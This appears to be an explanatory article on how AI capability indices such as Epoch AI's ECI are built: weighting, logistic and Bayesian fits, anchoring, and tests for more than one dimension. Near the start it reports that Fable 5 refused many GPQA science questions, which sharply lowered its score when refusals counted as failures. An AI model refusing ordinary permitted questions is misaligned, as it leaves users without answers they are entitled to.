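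Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways. The model's score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which dropped it from second place to 94th. With a slope of 0.2, the difference equals 12 index points, or about ten months of progress at 14 points a year. Yet Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a tester who looked only at that index would have missed the problem.

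Which score to use depends on what the index is for. If refusals count as failures, the score measures what users get from Fable 5 alone. If the fallback model answers instead, it measures what they get from the two models together. Neither score isolates Fable 5's own ability. To measure that, Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without the fallback. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This comparison is fair to all three models, but it leaves out most of the sensitive science questions, so it covers a narrower range of skills.

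ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize didn't want to expose its private questions. A score can therefore be missing from the table for reasons unrelated to the test's difficulty or the model's ability.

### How many scores each model needs

Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer scores. A model with a single score gives the fit no information about the benchmarks, because some value of its capability will match that score whatever the benchmark's difficulty. A model with *n* scores adds *n* data points and one unknown, its capability, which leaves *n* − 1 data points to help place the benchmarks relative to one another. Using several scores also limits the effect of one lucky or unlucky result. The exact cutoff seems to matter little, since Ho and colleagues got very similar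 results with others.

At first the ECI had the same minimum of four scores, but Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalization. The usual normalization sets random guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1, so on a test with four options per question, a raw score of 30% becomes (30 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 0.07, and wouldn't count toward the four.

The new rule excludes models whose scores are nearly all at the extremes. With a slope of 0.21, Epoch AI's estimate for the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 index points, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.3. A single error in the answer key can cause that one-point difference in score. Four scores of 99% would satisfy the old rule but show little more than that the model is too good for those four tests. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including the extreme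 ones, because even a score near zero on a hard benchmark helps set an upper bound on a model's capability. The drawback is that new models that are far ahead can't enter the index until they have scores on enough tests that still challenge them.

### Three ways of setting the weights

Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its index itself. The current version groups nine tests into four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The weights are public, so anyone can calculate how a change in one score affects the total.

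Such weights also involve judgments about what matters. On AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge, Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 72.6% of the time, against 63.6% for Fable 5. The version of the index introduced in June 2026 gave accuracy a weight of 8% and avoiding false answers a weight of 4%, so the two changes together lowered Fable 5.1's score on the index by about 0.2 points. Without the penalty for false answers, its score would have risen slightly.

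Changing the tests in an index can change every score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its index to version 4.2 and then 4.3. It removed GPQA Diamond, which had become saturated, added harder tasks, and gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers because developers can't train for those as easily. Four models scored 12 to 14 points lower after these changes.

| Model | Score on September 1 | Score in version 4.3 |
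|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

Replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0, at the same 10% weight, accounts for about four points of Fable 5.1's loss. The model scored 91.4% on the old version and 52.0% on the new one. These four models stayed in the same order, but at the top, Fable 5.1 went from leading GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2 of the index to tying with it in version 4.3. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, switched to the ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index had scores only for the newest models.

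Another approach bases the weights on a theory of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper derives ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research into how people's test results correlate. Each ability has a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

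Because the ten abilities are fixed in advance, a developer can't raise the total by adding tests that its model is good at. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the theory's origin is separate from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and how to weight them. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage would get nine points for those two abilities, as many as one with 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. He considers an inability to retain anything new the more serious failure. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that in an ordinary average, great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another.

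GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, so a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give it zero overall instead of 57%. The psychological theory doesn't imply either result. GPT-5 also has the full 10% for mathematics, so later models can't score higher there even if they are better at it. This cap suits a definition of human-level ability, but not an index that has to track models beyond that level. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict which work AI will automate.

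The ECI derives its benchmark weights from the data. The fit estimates each benchmark's slope and how much its scores scatter around the curve, and it gives more weight to steep benchmarks with little scatter. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Near the middle of the range, an error of a few percentage points on WeirdML shifts the estimated capability about 2.6 times as far as the same error on ARC-AGI. Adding new benchmarks doesn't require removing old ones, so the record stays continuous, though each new fit can move earlier scores by a few points.

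With this method, nobody has to set a weight for each skill, but benchmarks that agree with the others have the most influence. If a test measures a useful skill that has little to do with the rest, its scores will scatter widely around the curve and it will have little influence. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its own field. The choice of benchmarks also acts as a weighting, because adding five more mathematics tests gives mathematics more influence.

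## Fitting one scale to many benchmarks

A compiler who has filled in the score table still has to compare models that took different tests. Ho and colleagues assume that each model has one capability, the same on every benchmark, and that each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, the same for every model. Their equation predicts any cell of the table from these three numbers:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

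The expected score of model m on benchmark b is σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%.

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for it. They expect smooth transitions between these ranges, so they use an S-shaped curve. They say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, but they wanted to see how well the simplest approach would work.

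### What the slope does

Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still behave differently. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

At its midpoint, the curve rises by α/4 per point of capability, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. Ten points of capability centered on the midpoint add 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model would go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a few points of capability.

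A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only for a short time. If the best models gained 14 points a year on the common scale, they would take almost four years to climb from 10% to 90% on WeirdML, a shallow benchmark, and a year and a half on ARC-AGI, a steep one. Shallow benchmarks are therefore useful for connecting models released years apart.

### Linking models that share no test

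Suppose two tests, A and B, both have a slope of 0.1. We set the capability of model 1 at 130. It scores 50% on test A, so the difficulty of A is also 130.

Model 2 scores 73% on test A. The logistic curve gives 73% at x = 1. With a slope of 0.1, this puts the model's capability 10 points above test A's difficulty of 130, at 140. Model 2 scores 27% on test B, which corresponds to x = −1, so test B's difficulty is 10 points above the model's capability, at 150.

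Model 3 takes only test B and scores 62%. That corresponds to an x of about 0.5, or 5 points above test B's difficulty, so model 3 is at 155 on the scale. This is 25 points above model 1, although the two models have no test in common. The scores in brackets are the equation's predictions for the empty cells.

| Model | Test A (difficulty 130) | Test B (difficulty 150) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
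| 1 | 50% | (12%) | 130 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| 3 | (92%) | 62% | 155 |

The whole comparison depends on model 2. If bad luck had lowered its score on test B from 27% to 22%, test B would have come out at 152.7, and model 3 would have gained 2.7 points with the same answers. With ten such linking models and independent errors, the typical error would be less than a third as large.

Training a model for one benchmark distorts the scale more than chance variation in scores does. Suppose that model 2's true ability is 135, but its developer has trained it on tasks like those in A, so it scores 73% there instead of 62%. It scores 27% on B, which is what a model at 135 would score if B's difficulty were 145. The calculation still puts B at 150 and model 3 at 155, both five points too high. Adding more linking models doesn't correct this if their developers all trained them for the same test.

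### The least-squares fit

In the example, we knew the slopes and could work from one test to the next. In a real table, the slopes are also unknown, most models have several scores, and the scores don't agree perfectly. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate all the unknowns at once. Each of their 179 models has one unknown and each of their 38 benchmarks has two, for a total of 255. Fixing two of these defines the scale, which leaves 253 to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per unknown.

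The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so at first it predicts 50% for every cell. It subtracts each prediction from the actual score, squares the differences and adds them up. Then it adjusts all the unknowns together to reduce this total, and repeats this until the total stops shrinking. The fit takes a few seconds.

Ho and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the squares of the estimates, a technique called regularization. Without it, some estimates could grow without limit. For example, if a model scored 100% on all its tests, every increase in its estimated capability would improve the fit slightly. With the penalty, increases beyond some point add more to the penalty than they improve the fit. The penalty also biases the estimates slightly toward zero, most strongly where there is the least data.

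Least squares gives one best estimate for each unknown but no probability that the true value lies nearby. Ho and colleagues set their error bars by moving an estimate away from its best value until the total error had risen by 5%. A long bar means the data constrain the estimate poorly. But the 5% cutoff is arbitrary, so it is unknown how often such a bar should contain the true value.

Plain least squares also gives equal weight to errors of the same size. It counts a miss of five percentage points the same on a reliable benchmark as on an erratic one, and the same at a score of 50% as at 98%, where a miss that large is much more surprising.

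### Choosing the zero and the unit

The scores can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. If we add 1,000 to every capability and difficulty in the linking example, every difference C − D stays the same, and so does every predicted score. We can also divide all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and multiply the slopes by 10. Model 2's capability is then 14, test A's difficulty is 13, and the slope is 1, so x is still 1. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, meaning that different sets of numbers fit the data equally well.

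Ho and colleagues anchor the scale to WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which convert directly to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

The ECI instead uses two models as anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues estimated the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, 0.84 units below GPT-5. If that gap equals 20 points, one unit equals about 24 points and GPT-4 scores 125. If the anchor is the October 2024 version, which they estimated at 1.97, one unit equals about 29 points and GPT-4 scores 119. The order of the models is the same either way.

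Anchoring also does not settle whether equal distances on the scale represent equal gains in ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that modelling assumptions determine the intervals. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% is the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%, but under a straight line the first rise would be larger.

### The Bayesian fit

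On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI announced a new way of fitting the ECI. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: the uncertainty estimates are better justified, and users can compare models directly. The equation linking capability, difficulty and slope is still the one Ho and colleagues used.

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, which is how plausible each value of an unknown is before seeing the data. It combines the prior with the likelihood, which is how probable the observed scores would be if a given value were correct. The result, called the posterior, gives a range of values with a probability attached.

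Suppose that scores on test A, which has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, typically deviate from the curve by five percentage points near the middle. A model scores 73%. This score is about nine times as likely if the model's capability is 140 as if it is 145. If we had no reason to prefer either value beforehand, 140 is now about nine times as plausible. Comparing all possible values in the same way gives a 90% probability that the model's capability is between about 136 and 144. In the real fit, the test's difficulty and slope are also uncertain, which widens the range.

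Epoch AI models the scores with a beta distribution, a family of probability curves that covers only values between 0 and 1. It therefore gives no probability to a score of 104%, as a bell curve could. For an expected score μ, the standard deviation is

2s_b√(μ(1 − μ)),

where s_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If s_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The corresponding distribution is Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), with κ = (1 − 4s_b²)/(4s_b²), which equals 24 in this case. The separate s_b for each benchmark is how the fit gives erratic benchmarks less weight.

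Epoch AI sets the priors on a raw scale, before converting the results into ECI points.

| Unknown | Prior on the raw scale | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Every value from −50 to 50 equally plausible | None |
| Difficulty | Every value from −50 to 50 equally plausible | The difficulties add up to 0 |
| Slope | Log-normal with a median of 1 | The slopes multiply to 1 |
| Noise | Log-normal around a typical value, itself initially centered on 10 percentage points | Below 50 percentage points |

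The constraints on difficulty and slope fix the zero and the unit of the raw scale. The priors for capability and difficulty are so wide that they hardly affect the estimates for a model or benchmark with good data. For instance, if a typical slope on the ECI scale were 0.1, the raw range from −50 to 50 would span 1,000 ECI points.

The priors for slope and noise are more informative. A log-normal distribution describes quantities that vary by multiplicative factors, so half the typical value is as plausible as double. The fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much their slopes vary. If a new benchmark has only a few scores, its estimated slope stays close to the typical one, but more scores can move it away.

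No formula gives the posterior for hundreds of connected unknowns, so Epoch AI uses a program that draws thousands of complete sets of values, with more plausible sets turning up more often. Each set contains a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. These values are strongly correlated. If a set makes a hard benchmark more difficult, for example, it also has to make the models that did well on it more capable. A short pilot run estimates the correlations, which reduces the work in the main run from about 12,000 draws per chain to 1,000. (A chain is one sequence of draws, and Epoch AI runs four.)

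Epoch AI then checks that the four chains agree closely and that each unknown has the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws. If a fit fails either check, the program repeats it with more draws. These checks catch calculation errors, but the chains can agree even if the equation is wrong.

A model's published ECI is the average of its capability over the draws. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws, so the model's capability lies inside it with 90% probability if the equation and the priors are right. The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks or about whether one number can describe a model.

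Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, because Epoch AI rescales every draw to put them at exactly 130 and 150. Their uncertainty appears in the other models' scores instead. Suppose in one draw these two anchors are 2 raw units apart and a newer model is 1.6 units above GPT-5. The newer model's ECI is then 150 + 20 × 1.6/2, or 166. If the anchors are 2.2 units apart in another draw, the same 1.6-unit lead gives an ECI of 164.5. The effect grows with distance from the anchors, so it matters most for the strongest new models.

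We can also use the draws to estimate the probability that one model is ahead of another. In September 2026, before the change of method, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. To assess a two-point lead like Astra's, we can count the draws in which the leader is ahead. If it is ahead in 3,400 of 4,000 draws, the probability is 85%.

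Comparing the two models' intervals is less reliable than subtracting their scores within each draw, because the intervals can overlap even when one model is almost certainly ahead. If both models took the same hard benchmark, a draw in which that benchmark is more difficult raises both scores, so much of the uncertainty cancels when we subtract one from the other.

### When the data can't place a model or benchmark

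Two groups of benchmarks may have no models in common. Suppose some models were tested only on old benchmarks and the rest only on new ones. We could then raise every capability and difficulty in the newer group by 50 points without changing any predicted score. A regularized least-squares fit would still give a definite answer, but the penalty would determine the distance between the groups. A Bayesian fit with wide priors would reveal the problem through very wide intervals. Before trusting either fit, someone compiling the scores can count how many models each pair of benchmarks shares, as Ho and colleagues did. Their minimum number of scores per model serves the same purpose.

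The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate when every model scores near zero. Suppose a model at 145 scores 1% and a model at 150 scores 2%. The curve through these two points has a slope of 0.14 and a difficulty of 178. If the second model had scored 3% instead, the slope would be 0.22 and the difficulty 166. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, one more correct answer would lower the estimated difficulty by 12 points, close to a year of progress. Ho and colleagues think their fit tends to overestimate difficulty in such cases.

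Using a typical slope from other benchmarks makes the estimate more stable, though not necessarily accurate. If the model at 150 scores 2%, a slope of 0.1 implies a difficulty of 189 and a slope of 0.2 implies 169. Only scores from the middle of the range can show which slope is correct.

At the other end, a frontier model can score near the top of almost every test. *a benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy version of the ECI to show how quickly the estimate then loses precision. A score of 50% on the private FrontierMath Tier 4 problems puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The margin of error is the benchmark's noise divided by the slope of the curve at that score, and the curve is almost flat near the top.

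The loss of precision depends on how noise varies with the score. The toy calculation uses the same noise at 95% as at 50%. With Epoch AI's formula, in which noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 points instead of 4. Luck matters less near the top because chance has little effect on the score of a model that almost always succeeds. But errors in the answer key don't shrink near the top, so if they are what keeps a model at 95%, the 1.7-point figure understates the uncertainty.

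The beta distribution can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI clips them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of these values affects the results. A single benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and noise of 10 percentage points can illustrate this. The capability that best fits a perfect score, taken alone, is 18 points above the benchmark's difficulty if the score is clipped to 99%, 22 points above at 99.9%, and 25 points above at 99.99%.

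A model's other scores limit this effect, and Epoch AI's inclusion rule requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But a perfect score shows only that the model's ability is well above the test's difficulty, and the data provide no basis for choosing whether to record it as 99% or 99.99%. Whoever compiles the index can repeat the fit with different limits to see which models' estimated abilities change. Another option is to treat 100% as "at least this high", a standard technique for measurements that fall beyond the end of a scale.

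### Past scores that move

The fit estimates everything together, so new data can shift a model's score slightly even when that model's own data haven't changed, as Epoch AI warns. For example, a hard benchmark may get its first mid-range scores when stronger models take it. Those scores change the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope, which changes the estimates for all the models that took it earlier.

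The paper by Ho and colleagues contains an example. Their main fit used data from 2023 or later, and they added about 100 older scores in a separate check. The last two columns show how far each model is along the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Model | Main fit | With older scores | Position in main fit | Position with older scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 | 47% | 46% |
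| o1 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 65% | 65% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 2.48 | 87% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 2.61 | 100% | 100% |

All five values moved, and the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shrank by 6%, but the models' relative positions hardly changed. Nearly all of the movement was a shift and rescaling of all the values together, which anchoring the scale to two models would have removed. This was a mild test because the added scores were for old models. New results on hard benchmarks can change the relative positions of frontier models even if the scale is anchored.

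Scores can also change because of the anchors. If new data bring the raw estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 closer together, Epoch AI has to stretch the scale to keep them 20 points apart, which raises the score of every model above GPT-5. Epoch AI says it may also revisit the anchor values.

Refitting the scale can change old models' scores, so someone who compares a new model's score with one from last year's table may mistake the effect of refitting for progress. Both scores should come from the same fit. Checking an old forecast requires the old table as well, because today's estimates for last year's models use information that nobody had when the forecast was made.

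### Robustness checks

Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with different choices to see how much the results changed. Many of these checks concern the speed of progress. In the main fit, the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points (at 24 points per unit).

One test of the choice of benchmarks was to remove a random part of the collection 100 times and fit the rest. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend evidently doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks. But random removal can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as a lean toward mathematics, because most random parts of the collection would share it too.

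Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates very little. Including models with fewer scores produced more outliers, which are models rated much stronger or weaker than expected.

They also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. In cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out part of the data and predicts it from the rest, both versions had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, so the data don't clearly favor either shape. The choice still matters near 0 and 100%, where the logistic curve keeps rising slowly and the cut-off line is flat.

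Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers optimize their models for particular benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a score on it. To make the optimized-for benchmarks and the rest similar in difficulty, they kept only those from 2024 or later. They then estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two to three months of progress.

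The difference could easily be due to chance. When Ho and colleagues randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups, gaps at least as large appeared in 10 to 37% of cases, depending on the anchor. With only about 20 benchmarks, the check could have missed a moderate effect. Published scores are also a poor indicator of which benchmarks a developer optimized for, since it can report results on benchmarks it didn't train for and omit results on ones it did. The result is evidence against a very large distortion across the benchmarks as a whole, but a single developer could still have inflated its own models' scores.

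Adding the older scores changed the rate most, from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Slower progress before 2023 may explain part of the drop, but the older data also come from a handful of models, with few benchmarks linking them to later ones. In this fit, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.0, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller. They also warn that their estimates for the oldest models are especially unreliable.

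## Deciding whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues varied the data and the curve in their robustness checks, but still gave each model a single capability number. If one number is enough, two models rated 150 should get about the same score on every benchmark, apart from chance. If one is better at programming and the other at mathematics, the index will mispredict the scores of both, and more data of the same kind won't fix this. A second number per model could capture the difference, but whoever compiles the index has to estimate it from the same sparse table.

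### Counting dimensions

Factor analysis looks for a small set of factors, or unobserved dimensions, that can reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. With two factors, it describes the standardized score of model m on benchmark b as

z(m, b) = l_b1 f_m1 + l_b2 f_m2 + e(m, b).

The two f values are the model's positions on the factors. The two l values are loadings, which measure how strongly the benchmark depends on each factor, and the error term e is whatever is specific to that benchmark. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that PCA has no such error term. If an odd answer format lowers some models' scores on one benchmark, factor analysis can attribute the effect to that benchmark, whereas PCA absorbs it into the components.

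Suppose many models take two programming tests and two mathematics tests. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.8, and tests of different subjects correlate at 0.5. Each test's scores are standardized to have a variance of 1, so the total variance to explain is 4.

| Component | Weights on programming tests | Weights on mathematics tests | Variance explained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.8 | 70% |
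| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 3 and 4 | differences between tests of the same subject | | 0.2 each | 5% each |

Component 1 has only positive weights, so it measures a model's overall level. Component 2 is high for models that are better at programming than at mathematics.

Statisticians have several rules for deciding how many components to keep. The Kaiser criterion keeps those that explain more than 1 unit of variance, the amount in a single test. Parallel analysis shuffles each test's scores among the models, repeats the PCA, and keeps only the components that explain more variance than the shuffled ones. With many models, every shuffled component explains about 1 unit. Both rules would therefore discard component 2, which explains 0.8 units, even though the example was built with a real difference between the subjects. A large first component leaves little variance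 for the others, so when either rule keeps only one component, that is weak evidence that there is only one dimension.

We can test directly whether the extra dimension is useful by predicting held-out scores. Suppose we hide some scores on the second programming test and predict them from the average of the other three tests. The R² is 0.49. Giving the other programming test more weight than the mathematics tests raises the R² to 0.66. With only a few models, chance would distort the estimated weights, and the more flexible prediction could do worse.

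Data can show that two numbers are useful without showing which two abilities a model "really" has. For example, a model that scores 70% in programming and 50% in mathematics can also be described as averaging 60% and scoring 20 points higher in programming. Both descriptions contain the same information, so they lead to the same predictions.

### Three factors, or one

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors that together explained about 82% of the variance in scores. They analyzed 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. They interpreted the factors as comprehension (33% of the variance), reasoning (31%) and core language modeling (17%), which is the ability to predict the next word in ordinary text.

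Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor but at −0.50 with the language modeling factor. A single score would hide this contrast. But 29 models are few for 27 tasks, and the factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually require at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis produced nearly the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models.

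Using data from 591 AI models on 12 tests, Ilić and Gignac instead found one strong general factor that explained 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors modeled on human abilities, but that version gave impossible negative variances. Although parallel analysis had favored a single dimension, a statistical model with only one factor didn't fit well, as one would expect from the invented example. A general factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading did fit. They chose this version after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation on other AI models.

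With only five benchmarks, Krakauer found an even larger first component, explaining 90% of the variance. The second, at about 7%, separated school arithmetic and programming from competition mathematics and advanced science. After removing the first component, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets some of these as trade-offs between abilities. However, removing the first component itself produces negative correlations. If the five benchmarks have equal weights in that component, each model's remainders must add up to zero. If the remainders also have equal variance, their correlations average −0.25 whatever the data.

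The number of factors depends on the choice of tests as well as the models, which explains much of the disagreement about it. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of text prediction, which formed a factor of their own. Ilić and Gignac included none, and nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating the abilities that tasks demand, cites the two studies as an example of conflicting results from tests that don't cover a broad enough range.

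Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) repeated the exercise on the much broader data behind the ECI, with a PCA of benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the 12 benchmarks that mattered most.

The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of long computer tasks, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company, and negative weights on tests of vision and on FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. PCA had no information about who made each model, so this grouping is better evidence of a real dimension than the component's size is.

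Epoch AI filled each gap in the table with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks also have similar scores on others, which is part of what the analysis is meant to test. An analyst can check how much the filling affects the findings by deleting known scores, filling them in the same way and comparing the results.

### Residuals and domain indices

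Someone who has already built a one-number index can look for specialization in its residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. Ho and colleagues found that their predictions matched the data fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google for images.

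A single residual is weak evidence. If predictions typically miss by 10 percentage points, a model that scores 8 points above its prediction may have done so by chance. If nine models from one developer score 8 points above theirs on average, and their errors are independent, the typical error of that average is only 3.3 points. The errors of successive models aren't fully independent, but a pattern that lasts through several generations is still hard to attribute to chance.

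Epoch AI also fits separate indices to benchmarks from single domains. In May 2026, Barry reported that Claude models did better on the software engineering index, SWE-ECI, than their general ECI implied, and worse on the mathematics index, Math-ECI. The software advantage appeared in most Claude generations. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the Math-ECI scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECI. A forecaster who always subtracted a fixed amount from Claude's predicted mathematics scores would have underestimated these two models.

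In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index but trailed it by three on software engineering. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. Suppose that a new software benchmark has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2, and that a point means the same on both indices.

| Model | ECI | SWE-ECI | Score predicted from ECI | Score predicted from SWE-ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
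| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 55% | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | 45% | 60% |

Someone choosing a model for programming would pick a different one depending on which index they used. The general index is an accurate average, but it includes mathematics and other skills they may not need.

A domain index can also show that a group of models lags by a different amount in one field than it does overall. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Barry used a Cyber ECI to estimate that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the closed models in cybersecurity. A general index can't provide that figure. But a domain index uses fewer benchmarks, so one flawed test or lucky result affects it more.

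### A model with four axes

People's strengths differ from those of language models more than Claude's differ from GPT's. Most people solve almost all the puzzles in VPCT, a test of visual physics, but do no better than chance on GPQA's science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models fits both tests. In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an extension of the ECI that gives every test-taker, including several groups of people, four ability scores instead of one.

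The expected score of test-taker m on benchmark b is

c_b + (1 − c_b) × σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 + a_b3 θ_m3 + a_b4 θ_m4 − d_b).

The four θ values are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a values are the benchmark's loadings, which are all positive. The difficulty d_b is the level the weighted sum must exceed for the score to pass the midpoint. The guessing floor c_b is the score expected from random answers.

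Suppose a four-option benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and loadings of 1.5 on the first ability, 0.5 on the second, and close to 0 on the others.

| Test-taker | First ability | Second ability | Weighted sum minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Q | 0 | 2 | −1 | 45% |
| R | 1 | 3 | 1 | 80% |

P and Q have the same total ability, but P does much better because the benchmark depends mostly on the first ability. R matches P by making up for a weaker first ability with a strong second one. The assumption that one ability can make up for another is doubtful for tasks that need both at once, because a model that can't read a diagram can't solve a problem about it, however good its mathematics. The lab tried multiplying the abilities' contributions instead of adding them, but the calculation didn't converge. An intermediate version converged only under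 heavy constraints and predicted worse.

Only 6% of the score table was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and loadings explained these scores equally well, so repeated runs of the program produced different axes. The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first partly ranks the human groups. For example, an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The second is that each release in a model family is probably better than the previous one, with larger expected gains after longer gaps.

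The lab compared versions using leave-one-out prediction, which estimates how well a fit would predict each score if that score were missing. It adds up the logarithms of the probability densities that the fit gives to the actual scores, so doubling the density for one score adds 0.69. The differences below are relative to the final version, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Different sets of axes found | Difference in predictive score |
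|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | −1,000 (33) |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 2 | −191 (14) |
| Four axes, neither assumption | 2 | −107 (18) |
| Four axes, human ranking only | 2 | −109 (17) |
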